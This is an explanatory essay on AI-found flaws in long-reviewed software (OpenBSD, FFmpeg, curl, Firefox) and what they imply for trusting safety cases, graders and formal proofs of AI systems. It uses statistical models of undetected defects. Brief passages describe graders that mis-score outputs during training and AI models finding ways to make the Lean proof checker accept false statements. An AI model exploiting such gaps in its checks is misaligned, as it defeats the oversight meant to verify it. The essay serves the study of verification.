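# What AI bug-finding implies for trust in the verification of AI systems

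## What has AI found in software that experts had reviewed for decades?

People who build or regulate AI systems need ways to check that a system has the properties its developers say it has, such as refusing to help with a weapon or doing its tasks honestly. Verification is any procedure for checking this, from a colleague reading the code to a computer checking a mathematical proof. Nearly all such procedures depend at some point on careful people examining something and finding nothing wrong. In 2026, AI models found serious flaws in programs that careful people had been examining for ten or twenty years, and in one case for twenty-seven. If experts missed these flaws in ordinary software, they may also have missed flaws in AI systems, which are newer and which fewer people have examined.

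The three kinds of check at issue are safety cases, graders and formal specifications. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer usually writes it, and other people look for flaws in it. A grader is the person, model or program that scores an AI system's outputs in training or testing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots, people compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and training pushes the chatbot towards outputs that the second model scores highly. If a grader wrongly scores an output highly, training can therefore push the system to produce more like it. A formal specification is an exact statement, in mathematical language, of what a program is supposed to do. A computer can check a proof that the program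 meets the specification, but the proof doesn't show that the specification is the right one.

A good result from any of these checks means only that nobody found a fault. Someone who reports a fault in a program can often supply an input that makes the program crash, and anyone can run that input. This external check confirms the defect without relying on whoever reported it. A report of no faults can't be confirmed this way, so it is only as reliable as the reviewer's detection rate (the share of the defects present that the reviewer would have found), and for most reviewers nobody has measured that rate. When an old flaw turns up in reviewed code, outsiders get a rare chance to assess the earlier reviewers' work.

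### The OpenBSD flaw

On April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model unusually skilled at computer security. Anthropic gave access only to about fifty organizations, to secure their own software, through a program called Project Glasswing. The same day, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) described flaws that the company's researchers had found with the model. The oldest was in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security.

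The flaw is in OpenBSD's code for TCP, the protocol computers use to send each other data reliably. The sender numbers every byte, and the receiver acknowledges what has arrived. Since 1998 OpenBSD has supported selective acknowledgement. This lets a receiver that has bytes 1 to 10 and 15 to 20 report both ranges, so the sender only needs to resend 11 to 14. The sender keeps a list of these gaps, called holes. When an acknowledgement arrives, the code goes through the list, shrinks or deletes any hole the acknowledgement covers, and adds a hole at the end if the acknowledgement reveals a new gap.

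Two oddities in this code look harmless. The first is that, before using the list, the code checks that the end of the acknowledged range lies within the data currently in transit but does not check the start. A reviewer who notices this can reason that it makes no difference, because acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging bytes 1 to 10.

The other oddity is in the step that adds a new hole. The code attaches the new entry to the last one in the list. If the same acknowledgement has just deleted the only hole, the list is empty, and the machine crashes when it tries to write to the missing entry. A reviewer can dismiss this too, by reasoning that no acknowledged range could both delete the hole and trigger the addition. The range would have to start at or before the beginning of the hole, but also after the highest byte acknowledged so far, which lies beyond the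 hole.

TCP byte numbers have 32 bits, so they return to zero after about 4.3 billion. OpenBSD worked out which of two numbers came first by subtracting one from the other and looking at the sign. This is like measuring the shorter way round a clock face. Eleven is two hours before one, while six is five hours before eleven and five hours after one. Six is therefore both before eleven and after one, even though eleven is before one. This contradiction arises only when one number is on the far side of the dial from the other two. Genuine traffic never contains such a number, because all the bytes in transit have numbers close together. A check on the start of the range would have rejected one, but the code lacked that check.

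This structure largely explains why the flaw lasted. Each of the two reassuring judgments is correct as long as the rest of the code behaves as intended, and a reader has to consider both together, along with the behavior of the subtraction, to see that they fail together. Random testing was also unlikely to find the flaw, because a start value satisfies both comparisons only if it falls within a band as wide as the distance from the hole to the highest acknowledged byte, out of 4.3 billion possible values, and the list must contain a single hole at that moment.

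### The FFmpeg flaw

FFmpeg is a library for encoding and decoding video and images, and nearly every major service that handles video relies on it. Security researchers have tested it heavily by fuzzing, which means feeding a program millions of randomly generated files and watching for crashes. They have also written papers on how to fuzz media libraries like it.

In H.264, a widely used video format, each frame consists of one or more slices, which are runs of 16-by-16-pixel blocks. When the decoder smooths the edges between blocks, it sometimes needs pixels from a neighboring block, but only if that block belongs to the same slice. FFmpeg therefore keeps a table with the number of the slice that owns each block position. Each entry has 16 bits, so it can hold values from 0 to 65,535. At the start, the program fills the table with 65,535 to mark every position as not owned by any slice.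 The counter that numbers the slices has 32 bits, and FFmpeg sets no limit on it.

Real video uses a handful of slices per frame, so nothing goes wrong. But in a frame with 65,536 slices, the last one is numbered 65,535 (the count starts at zero), which is also the value the table uses to mark an empty position. A block of that slice at the edge of the picture has no left-hand neighbor, so the table holds the empty marker for that position. Because the marker matches the block's own slice number, the decoder proceeds as if the neighbor existed and writes outside the memory reserved for the picture. Carlini and colleagues did not rate the flaw as critical because it affects only a few bytes and they thought a working attack would be hard to build.

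Fuzzers had almost no chance of finding this bug, because random generation is very unlikely to produce a frame with that many slices, and frames with fewer slices show no symptom. A tool that records which lines the tests have exercised would have shown this comparison running constantly and giving the right answer. Experienced human readers probably had little reason to question the code, because filling a table with −1 to mean "empty" is standard practice in C, even though −1 and 65,535 are the same pattern in 16 bits.

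The clash of values dates from 2003, when a developer added the H.264 code, but it became a vulnerability only in 2010, when somebody reorganized that code. A reviewer who noticed the clash in 2003 and dismissed it as harmless would have been right at the time, but that judgment would have become wrong seven years later, with nobody revisiting it.

### The search and its price

The method was simple. The researchers put a program and its source code in a container, an environment isolated from the internet, and let the model run commands there. In a one-paragraph prompt, they essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability. In a typical run, the model read code, guessed what might go wrong, ran the program to test the guess, and repeated these steps, adding debugging output where it helped. It finished by either stating that there was no bug or writing a report with an input and steps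 to reproduce the fault.

The researchers first had the model rate every file from 1 (for example, a list of constants) to 5 (for example, code that parses raw data from the internet). They started with the highest-rated files and pointed each run at a different file to keep hundreds of runs from finding the same flaw. Finally, another run of the same model judged whether each reported bug was real and interesting.

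The search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost under $20,000, or less than $20 a run on average. FFmpeg took several hundred runs and cost roughly $10,000. The OpenBSD runs produced several dozen findings besides the TCP crash, which was the most serious. The run that found the crash cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Most of the OpenBSD runs must have found nothing new, so a single run that found no bug was weak evidence that OpenBSD had none, even though the model was strong enough to find a bug that reviewers had missed for 27 years.

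Most of the flaws that the researchers described concern memory safety, meaning that a program reads or writes memory it should not touch. They chose these flaws partly because they are easy to confirm. A tool called Address Sanitizer watches a program as it runs and halts it when it makes such an access, so a reported bug can be tested by checking whether it triggers the halt. When the team sent Mozilla 112 memory bugs in the Firefox browser that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found, every one proved real. The model could guess freely because an external test that was reliable and easy to run threw out the wrong guesses. This matters for what the finds imply about verifying AI systems, because no such tool exists for checking a paragraph of reasoning in a safety case.

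Rating a flaw's severity, by contrast, takes judgment. Anthropic hired security professionals to validate reports by hand before sending them on. Of 198 reports they had reviewed by April, they gave 89% the same severity rating as the model and 98% a rating within one level of the model's.

### How many of the finds have held up?

Carlini and colleagues wrote of thousands of other serious vulnerabilities, but outsiders could check very little of this at the time. Maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, and publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers, so the researchers could describe only a few examples, which they picked as particularly interesting. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objected that nobody can tell whether these examples are representative without knowing the rate of false alarms in the unfiltered output. Anthropic partly answered this by publishing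 cryptographic fingerprints of the reports it was holding back. These let others confirm later that a report existed on a given date and has not changed since, but they cannot show that the flaw in the report is real.

Counts published since then give a better answer. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that in May, nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed 21,119 of the 23,019 candidates. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of its finds in open-source software. The dashboard, last updated on November 2, combines finds from Mythos Preview and other Claude models.

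| Stage | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

The top row counts unreviewed candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any distinct crashes or vulnerability hypotheses that the model produced. Multiplying 37,966 by 94.2% would not reliably estimate the number of real flaws, because the outside firms have seen only about a sixth of the candidates. Anthropic puts the candidates that look most severe first in the queue, so a smaller share of the rest may well be real. The backlog exists because too few people are available to reproduce the findings, as Anthropic acknowledges in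 *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Maintainers have received 5,087 findings, 3,225 of them without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for the raw list.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) presents the same record as a failure. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, counts 217 fixes, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings, and doubts that these figures are consistent with a true-positive rate of 94.2%. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two sets of figures and found that the 217 fixes are only the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, whereas the figure of 629 counts all findings for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report.

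VulnCheck is partly right about duplicates. In Anthropic's ledger, a duplicate is a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, so the raw totals count some flaws more than once. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals after discovering how many of its reports repeated one another. VulnCheck's author takes the duplicates as a sign that other people found the flaws first while the reports sat waiting, but they don't show that.

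The model's severity ratings have proved less accurate than the early sample suggested. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real, but only 62.4% to be high or critical. That is hard to reconcile with exact agreement on severity in 89% of the first 198 reports, unless those reports were easier to rate. Maintainers gave even lower ratings. In one analysis, which Cornelißen cites through VulnCheck, the model put 91.5% of findings in the top two severity grades, while maintainers put 51.3% there.

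The 629 fixes are the most reliable figure in the record, because someone with no stake in Anthropic's statistics had to agree that each defect was real and change the code. However, a fix doesn't show that a defect was dangerous, because maintainers also fix many harmless ones.

### How large was the advance?

Everyone in this dispute accepts that AI finds real flaws in old code, but they disagree about whether Mythos Preview could do something that earlier and cheaper models could not.

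Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, gave eight small or inexpensive models the code around two of the showcased flaws. Fort's company, AISLE, sells a competing bug-finding system. One flaw, 17 years old and in the operating system FreeBSD, occurs when a program copies more data into a fixed-size space than fits. All eight models spotted it. The other, in OpenBSD, was much harder. One model recovered the whole chain of reasoning, another recovered part of it, and one declared the code robust.

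The test gave the models a lot of help. They saw only the relevant piece of code, and the question about OpenBSD included a hint to consider what happens when the sequence numbers wrap around, which is most of the answer. At a reader's suggestion, Fort then tested six models on the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, with three runs each. A model that reports a hole both before and after the repair has not really detected it. Only one model recognized in every run that the repaired code was safe, and three never did.

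*Needles and haystacks*, from the code-scanning company Semgrep, tested five models without that help, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each model received the complete files containing the two flaws and a plain request to find the vulnerability. None identified either flaw in eight runs. Other teams did better by improving the procedure around the model. Vidoc Security fed the code in chunks to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and reproduced or made progress on several of the showcased finds. AISLE's *System Over Model* responded to the complaint about isolated snippets with a tool that runs small models across an entire codebase. The tool repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw, but AISLE did not report the same success with the OpenBSD one.

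All of these reproductions share a weakness. Unlike the people who ran the original search, the people running them knew that a flaw existed and what it looked like, so they could recognize the right answer among the wrong ones. But older models had also found flaws that no one had pointed out to them. In February 2026, two months before the Mythos announcement, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had found over 500 vulnerabilities in open-source software, some of them decades old.

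Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence, found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at building working attacks. The research group could not tell whether the model was also ahead at finding flaws. New high-severity and critical vulnerabilities at 21 large organizations ran 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of the model, so either more searching or a better model could explain the increase. Epoch AI guessed that the advantage in finding flaws lay mostly in fewer false alarms and better judgment of what mattered. Mozilla's developers fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one Firefox release while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had found two releases earlier, but they may also have searched harder.

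Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* ranked Mythos 15th out of 17 setups by the share of known flaws it found, for one type of flaw in which a program lets a user open another user's records. This is some evidence against calling the model superhuman across the board, but the comparison was rough because Semgrep scored Mythos by a different method from the others and the Mythos setup was looking for many types of flaw at once.

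The hardest test was probably curl, a data-transfer program that its developers estimate has over twenty billion installations. It is among the most heavily audited programs written in C. By May 2026, other AI tools had led to between two and three hundred bug fixes in curl in under a year, and to the publication of a dozen or more vulnerabilities. A volunteer with access to Mythos Preview then used it to scan the code, and Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, received a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of work, the curl team confirmed only one, of low severity. Of the other four, three described behavior that curl's documentation already covers, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also listed about twenty further bugs, with almost no false alarms. Stenberg saw no evidence that the model found more advanced issues than earlier tools had.

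Later reports suggest that curl had more vulnerabilities left to find than it might have seemed. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes 45 supposed vulnerabilities that Anthropic's free scanning service sent the project in November. The team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned of. Some of the five may have been introduced with newer code. By then, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 from all sources. Part of that count predates the May scan, but reports of suspected new vulnerabilities were already arriving while Stenberg was writing up the May result.

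The November figures can also support both sides of the argument over false alarms. Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, which is close to the rate on Anthropic's dashboard. But only 11% of the reports were vulnerabilities by curl's standards, which the project had recently tightened.

### Could people have found these flaws?

A flaw could survive 27 years of review because people were unable to see it or because nobody had paid for such an extensive search. The word "superhuman" conflates these two explanations.

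Human experts could probably have found most of these bugs with enough time. The OpenBSD flaw can be explained in a few paragraphs with the help of a clock face. Stenberg noted that AI tools find new instances of familiar kinds of error, and he had not seen one report a new kind of vulnerability. According to Epoch AI's summary of their account, Mozilla's engineers considered the model comparable to elite security researchers and also saw no new classes of flaw. But AI has made thorough searches cheaper. A volunteer project could not hope to pay human experts for a thousand separate attempts to find flaws in one operating system, each starting from a particular file. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, estimated that AI models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (paid attempts to break into one's own systems) in under three weeks.

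The number of attempts cannot fully explain these finds, though. Semgrep gave capable models the right file and eight tries each, and they still missed the flaw, so repetition helps only above some level of ability. People's attempts also may not be independent. If every reader of the OpenBSD code assumes that a number cannot be both before the hole and after the highest acknowledged byte, the hundredth reader adds very little to the first. Carlini and colleagues lean towards a difference in kind, writing that the FFmpeg flaw, which every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed, points to a "qualitative difference" in what language models can do.

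To separate the two explanations, researchers could pay skilled people to make the same thousand attempts on the same files, without telling them whether or where a flaw existed, and count the flaws they found. None of the evidence so far comes from such an experiment.

Why reviewers missed these flaws matters for checks on AI. If people were unable to see them, adding more human readers to a safety case will not help much. If nobody had paid for enough review, more readers would help, and the problem with a review that found nothing is that it was too short. OpenBSD's reviewers had 27 years, but the people who read a safety case have to finish before the system goes into use.

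## How much should an old bug lower confidence in other things that were reviewed?

An old bug affects estimates of both how many defects remain in the code where it was found and how many defects careful reviewers usually miss. Now that OpenBSD's developers know about the crash in its networking code and can repair it, the discovery can justify more trust in the repaired code but less trust in the kind of review that missed the bug. A small statistical model shows when this happens and how far the doubt should spread to things that no AI has searched.

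### A model of surviving defects

Suppose the number of defects left in a program after review follows a Poisson distribution with mean m, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events such as misprints in a book. An AI search then finds each remaining defect with probability a, its detection rate, and the developers fix the defects it finds.

If we know both m, the mean number of defects, and a, the chance that the search finds each one, then the number found is no evidence about the number left. When independent coin tosses sort Poisson events into two groups, the sizes of the groups are independent. Here the number found has mean am and the number left has mean (1 − a)m. With m = 4 and a = 0.5, the search leaves two defects on average, whether it has found none or ten. Finding ten would imply that most of the defects were gone only if the total had been fixed in advance.

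The finds matter because nobody knows m. We can describe that uncertainty with a Gamma distribution, which has two parameters, shape and rate. Its average is the shape divided by the rate. With shape 1 and rate 1, the average is one surviving defect, and there is an even chance that the program has none.

The starting density of m is then proportional to e^(−m), and the probability of exactly k finds is proportional to m^k · e^(−am). Their product, m^k · e^(−(1 + a)m), is another Gamma distribution, with shape 1 + k and rate 1 + a. The new average of m is therefore (1 + k)/(1 + a). Since the search misses a share 1 − a of the defects, the expected number left after repair is (1 − a)(1 + k)/(1 + a).

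| Detection rate (a) | Defects found (k) | Expected defects left in the repaired item | Expected defects in a similar item nobody searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any search | – | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 0.32 | 3.2 |

With a detection rate of 0.5, two finds leave the estimated number of defects in the repaired program unchanged, because the evidence that the review missed defects offsets the benefit of the repairs. Five finds double the estimate, even though five defects have been removed. With a detection rate of 0.9, the same five finds cut it to about a third of a defect. In general, the repaired program deserves less trust than before the search only if the search finds more than 2a/(1 − a) defects, where a is the detection rate. That threshold is 2 for the weaker search and 18 for the stronger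 one.

The last column is for a second program that the same people reviewed in the same way, so it has the same m, and that no AI has searched. Finding five defects in the first program raises the expected number in the second from 1 to 4, or to about 3.2 if the search was the stronger one. The chance that the second program has no defects falls from 50% to about 5%, or about 8% with the stronger search. Nobody has repaired anything in this program, so nothing offsets the rise in expected defects. A company that runs a strong AI search over its main product and fixes the results may therefore have good reason to worry less about that product but more about everything else its reviewers have passed.

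The estimates move less if they were firmer beforehand. A Gamma distribution with shape 10 and rate 10 also has an average of one defect, but it represents the beliefs of someone with much more experience of the review method. Finding five defects at a detection rate of 0.5 raises this person's estimate for the unsearched program only to 1.4 and lowers the estimate for the repaired program to 0.7. An embarrassing find should therefore lower confidence more in a review method that had only a good reputation than in one with a long measured record.

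Nobody knows the detection rate of an AI search either, and a large number of finds is partly evidence that the search was good. Suppose detection rates of 0.5 and 0.9 seemed equally likely at the start, again using a prior with shape 1 and rate 1 for the number of bugs. Five finds are about 4.6 times as probable at 0.9, so the probability of that detection rate rises to 82%. The expected number of bugs left in the repaired program is then about 0.6. Uncertainty about the search matters much less for the unsearched program, where the estimate is 3.3.

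### What a clean record can show

In the model, a reviewer who would catch one defect in ten and reports none lowers the expected number only from 1 to 0.82.

The same mathematics applies to software that runs for a long time without failing. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers an observer who starts with almost no opinion about a system's failure rate and watches it run for t hours without a failure. The observer should put the chance of it surviving another s hours at t/(t + s), which is only one half when s equals t. Civil aviation requires failure rates of around one in a billion hours for the most critical systems. To get even odds of a billion hours without failure from testing alone, engineers would need to have already watched the system run for a billion hours without failure, which is more than 100,000 years.

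By this rule, 27 years without trouble from OpenBSD's TCP code would have justified even odds of another 27 years without trouble. But the rule holds only if future inputs resemble past ones, and an attacker who knows about the flaw can send input that genuine traffic never contains.

The age of the flaw is also a poor measure of how much attention the code received. It shows only how long people had to look, and nobody recorded how many did, for how long or how well. A period without reported flaws can even mean that few people understand the system yet. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, studied the time between a program's release and the discovery of its first vulnerabilities. They attributed the length of this early period mainly to how familiar the searchers were with the system, and less to the quality of the code. An AI system that has been in use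 for a few months without a reported flaw may still be in this early period.

### Searching twice

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate the detection rate without knowing the number of defects. Ecologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch is marked. Two teams can use it on a program. Suppose one team finds 20 defects, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The first team found 10 of the other's 15, so its detection rate is about two thirds and the program had about 30 defects. Together the teams found 25, which leaves about five undiscovered.

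The estimate comes out too low when some defects are much easier to find than others, because both teams then find the easy ones and their lists overlap heavily. It also comes out too low when the teams have similar habits.

Repeating one search has the same problem, and the error can be large. Suppose a program has ten easy defects, which a search finds 90% of the time, and ten hard ones, which it finds 5% of the time. The first search finds 9.5 defects on average. After those are fixed, an identical search finds 1.4. Once those are fixed too, about nine defects remain, nearly all of them hard. Someone who assumed a single detection rate would infer from the drop between searches that each one catches about 86% of the defects present, and that only a small fraction of one defect remains.

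### Do vulnerabilities run out?

Security researchers argued about a version of this problem in the mid-2000s. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla asked whether finding and fixing vulnerabilities leaves noticeably fewer of them. If it does, the rate of discovery in any one version of a program should fall as that version ages. Rescorla used a US government database to follow four operating systems from their release (Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0). Neither a straight line nor an exponential curve fitted to the counts showed a significant decline. When Rescorla grouped flaws by the year they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Pooling all the data, which exaggerates any decline, gave a half-life of about two and a half years, but the evidence was also consistent with no depletion at all.

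Rescorla's calculation assumed that every remaining flaw was equally likely to be found next, though he suggested that this is not quite true. Some flaws may be obvious enough for several people to find independently, while searching finds few of the many others. His example was OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers. People had recently found flaws in it that came from the original SSH code and had survived audits by the OpenSSH team.

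In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter replied in 2006 with data on OpenBSD, which they chose because its developers had long put security first. They traced 140 vulnerabilities, reported between May 1998 and November 2005, to the versions that introduced them. Of these, 87 were already in the code when the study period began. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. They tried seven statistical models of reliability growth, and the only one that fitted acceptably implied that people had found 67.6% of the old flaws by the end of the period, which would leave about 42 undiscovered.

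This was better evidence of depletion than Rescorla had, but the decline was slow. It took 2.6 years to find half of the reported old flaws, and the true median must be longer because some flaws were still hidden. An earlier paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005), used less data and predicted faster depletion. That paper now opens with a note to use the slower estimate instead.

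Ozment and Schechter also had no measure of effort, so they could not tell whether flaws had become rarer or people were looking less hard. Less effort is a real possibility, since Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) found in *Software Security Economics* that the number of vulnerabilities fixed in Mozilla's software changed in proportion to the number of people committing fixes.

Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*. Of their 263 vulnerabilities, 114 were found after the earlier study, or roughly eight a year, compared with about twenty a year before. They also counted, for each month, the flaws that were in OpenBSD at the time but were found only later. This count mostly fell over the years, as did a similar one for Firefox. Shi and colleagues warned that the recent values were probably too low, because people would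 keep finding flaws in recent versions.

The flaws that AI found in 2026 show how much this warning matters. The TCP flaw was in OpenBSD for nearly all of both study periods, yet it appears in neither count. Ninety percent of the OpenBSD flaws that Shi and colleagues dated had lasted less than 7.3 years, but they could only date flaws that somebody had found. Ozment and Schechter were probably right that searching reduces the number of flaws that the people and tools of the time can find. Rescorla also seems to have been right that many others remain, and AI can now find some of them.

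It is unclear whether AI will run out of flaws to find, and Firefox offers the longest series of results so far. In March, Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reported that a two-week search with Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 more after a later search with Mythos Preview. If nearly all of those were already in the code during the first search, that search found at most about 7.5% of the flaws (22 of 293). A later search can set an upper limit on an earlier search's detection rate, but not a lower limit, because both may have missed any number of other flaws.

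Mozilla closed 423 Firefox vulnerabilities in April, up from about two dozen in a typical earlier month, according to heise online's *As many Firefox vulnerabilities closed in April as in the previous two years*. In The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, called the defects "finite" and expected defenders to find them all. But in late October, Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) reported another 167 fixed vulnerabilities in one release, 108 of them high-severity. In November, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber, New AI Model Designed To Detect Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new security model had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the browser.

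These numbers do not form a trend, because the AI models differ, as presumably does the effort, and Firefox gains new code all the time. Mozilla has also changed how it counts. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that Mozilla used to group memory flaws found by its own staff under a single CVE number (the public identifier for a vulnerability) but now publishes a separate advisory for each one. They also note that Firefox has released new versions faster since September, and they advise against using CVE counts alone to measure security. The November finds do show that serious flaws remained in Firefox after months of AI searching. To test whether the flaws are running out, researchers would need to run the same AI model on the same old code with the same budget several times, fixing the flaws found after each run. Even then, a fall in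 the number of finds could mean only that the easy flaws had gone.

### Famous finds and large programs

The calculation with five finds treated the one searched program as if it had been picked at random. But people hear about the OpenBSD flaw because it was remarkable, and few people write about searches that find nothing.

This kind of selection can account for the whole effect. Suppose an AI with a detection rate of 0.5 searches ten programs that went through the same review and share the same m. It finds five defects in one program and none in the other nine. Someone who hears only about the first program will estimate four defects in the next unsearched one. With the whole record, the estimate is (1 + 5)/(1 + 10 × 0.5) = 1, the same as before the search. Judging a review method by its failures therefore requires knowing how many items the AI searched, including those where it found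 nothing.

A program's size also matters, because a huge program can contain a terrible flaw even if nearly every line was reviewed very well. The 1998 version of OpenBSD in Ozment and Schechter's study had about ten million lines of code. Across all versions, they counted 6.6 reported vulnerabilities per million lines. Shi and colleagues put the average density of flaws awaiting discovery at 3.86 per million lines for OpenBSD and 45.94 for Firefox. At OpenBSD's density, a program of 10,000 lines would contain 0.04 such flaws on average, and about 96% of programs that size would contain none. These densities leave out flaws that people had not found by 2020, but even if OpenBSD's true density were ten times as high, most programs of 10,000 lines would still contain none.

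### From operating systems to checks on AI

The estimate of four defects applies to an item with the same m as the searched program. A safety case, a grader or a formal specification for an AI system resembles OpenBSD far less than another operating system does. A crude way to adjust for this is to assign a probability that the two items have the same m. If that probability is one in five for a safety case, and the finds otherwise have no bearing on it, then five finds raise its expected number of defects from 1 to 1.6. A reasonable probability depends on how similar the two items are in their reviewers, the effort spent on review and how hard their defects are to find.

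OpenBSD's reviewers were unusually good. According to Ozment and Schechter, OpenBSD's developers carried out an extensive security audit before version 2.2 and repaired numerous vulnerabilities without reporting them. Reviewers of arguments about AI systems have had much less time to learn which mistakes are common, so a flaw that got past OpenBSD's developers should, if anything, lower our confidence in less practiced reviewers too. But many people who read the TCP code probably did so in order to change something, while a safety case can have readers whose only job is to find fault with it. Ordinary software projects also differ a great deal from each other. XRDS's *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution* found no general rise or fall in security bugs across many projects, though the counts in individual projects often rose or fell strongly. If we can infer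 little about one software project from another, we can infer even less about a safety case.

The difficulty of the faults is harder to compare. An argument can fail as the TCP code did, when two claims look harmless but each relies on the other. The arithmetic that joined the two steps in OpenBSD has no obvious counterpart in prose, but a reviewer also can't run prose to test a suspicion. It also isn't clear which faults to count. Ozment and Schechter cite an estimate of three to six defects of all kinds per thousand lines of well-written code, which is hundreds of times the density of reported vulnerabilities. Applying a software rate to safety cases requires deciding whether a mistaken step in an argument is more like an ordinary bug or a vulnerability, and the choice greatly changes the estimate.

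Reviewers may put more or less effort into a safety case than into OpenBSD. A safety case gets far less time in total, but it is also much shorter, so its readers may spend more time on each page than anyone has spent on each line of OpenBSD. Without records of the hours spent on each, the comparison is guesswork. AI developers could supply half of those records by logging who read which part of a safety case and for how long. They could also measure the detection rate directly by planting known faults in a copy and counting how many the reviewers catch. They would then have much less to infer from operating systems.

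Even if all three resemblances held, the same number of faults could matter more or less depending on what was reviewed. One flaw in FFmpeg lets an attacker write a few bytes in the wrong place. One fault in a safety case may be harmless if the argument has other, independent support, or it may leave the conclusion unsupported. When a single fault would do that, what matters is the chance that the argument has no faults, which fell from 50% to about 5% in the worked example. A fault in a grader can do damage repeatedly during training.

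The stakes are greatest where a safety case claims that failure is extremely unlikely. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) considers an expert who is not certain of a claim about a system's probability of failure. Say the expert is 99% confident that the system fails less than once in 100,000 uses. A cautious reader who knows nothing about the remaining 1% has to assume that the system might then fail every time, so the overall probability of failure could be as high as about one in a hundred. Nearly all of that comes from doubt about the expert's reasoning, not from the claimed failure rate. If old bugs in well-reviewed software persuade the reader to raise that doubt from 1% to 2%, the worst case roughly doubles, to about one in fifty.

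## Can a machine-checked proof still be wrong?

A computer checking a proof applies the same rules to every line, so nobody has to rely on an expert having read each step carefully. But the checker is also a program, and in July 2026 one of the most widely used checkers accepted a bogus disproof of a famous conjecture. Within a month, AI models had found several other ways to make it accept false statements.

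### How a proof assistant works

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such a check takes far too many steps to do by hand, so people use programs called proof assistants. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the most popular among mathematicians. Others include Rocq (called Coq until 2025), Isabelle and HOL Light.

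A proof in Lean can come from a mathematician, a language model or one of Lean's own search procedures. Lean's front end expands it into a fully detailed version, called a proof term, which a much smaller program, the proof kernel, then checks. The lecture notes *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describe this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms. If the kernel works, a mistake anywhere else can make Lean reject a valid proof but can't make it accept an invalid one, so someone can rely on an AI's proof without having to trust the AI.

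In Lean, a statement is a type, in the programming sense, and a proof of the statement is a value of that type. For example, a proof of "A and B" is a pair of proofs, one of A and one of B. A proof of "if A and B, then B and A" is a function that takes such a pair and returns it with its parts swapped. The kernel checks this proof by working out what type the function returns. Many programming languages use the same kind of check to stop a programmer from multiplying a price by a customer's name.

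*50 years of proof assistants* (Paulson, 2025) traces the kernel back to Edinburgh LCF, where a theorem is a protected type of data that the program can create only through the rules of inference. Systems built this way don't need to keep the proof once they have the theorem. Lean does keep it, so other people can check the same proof later with a different kernel.

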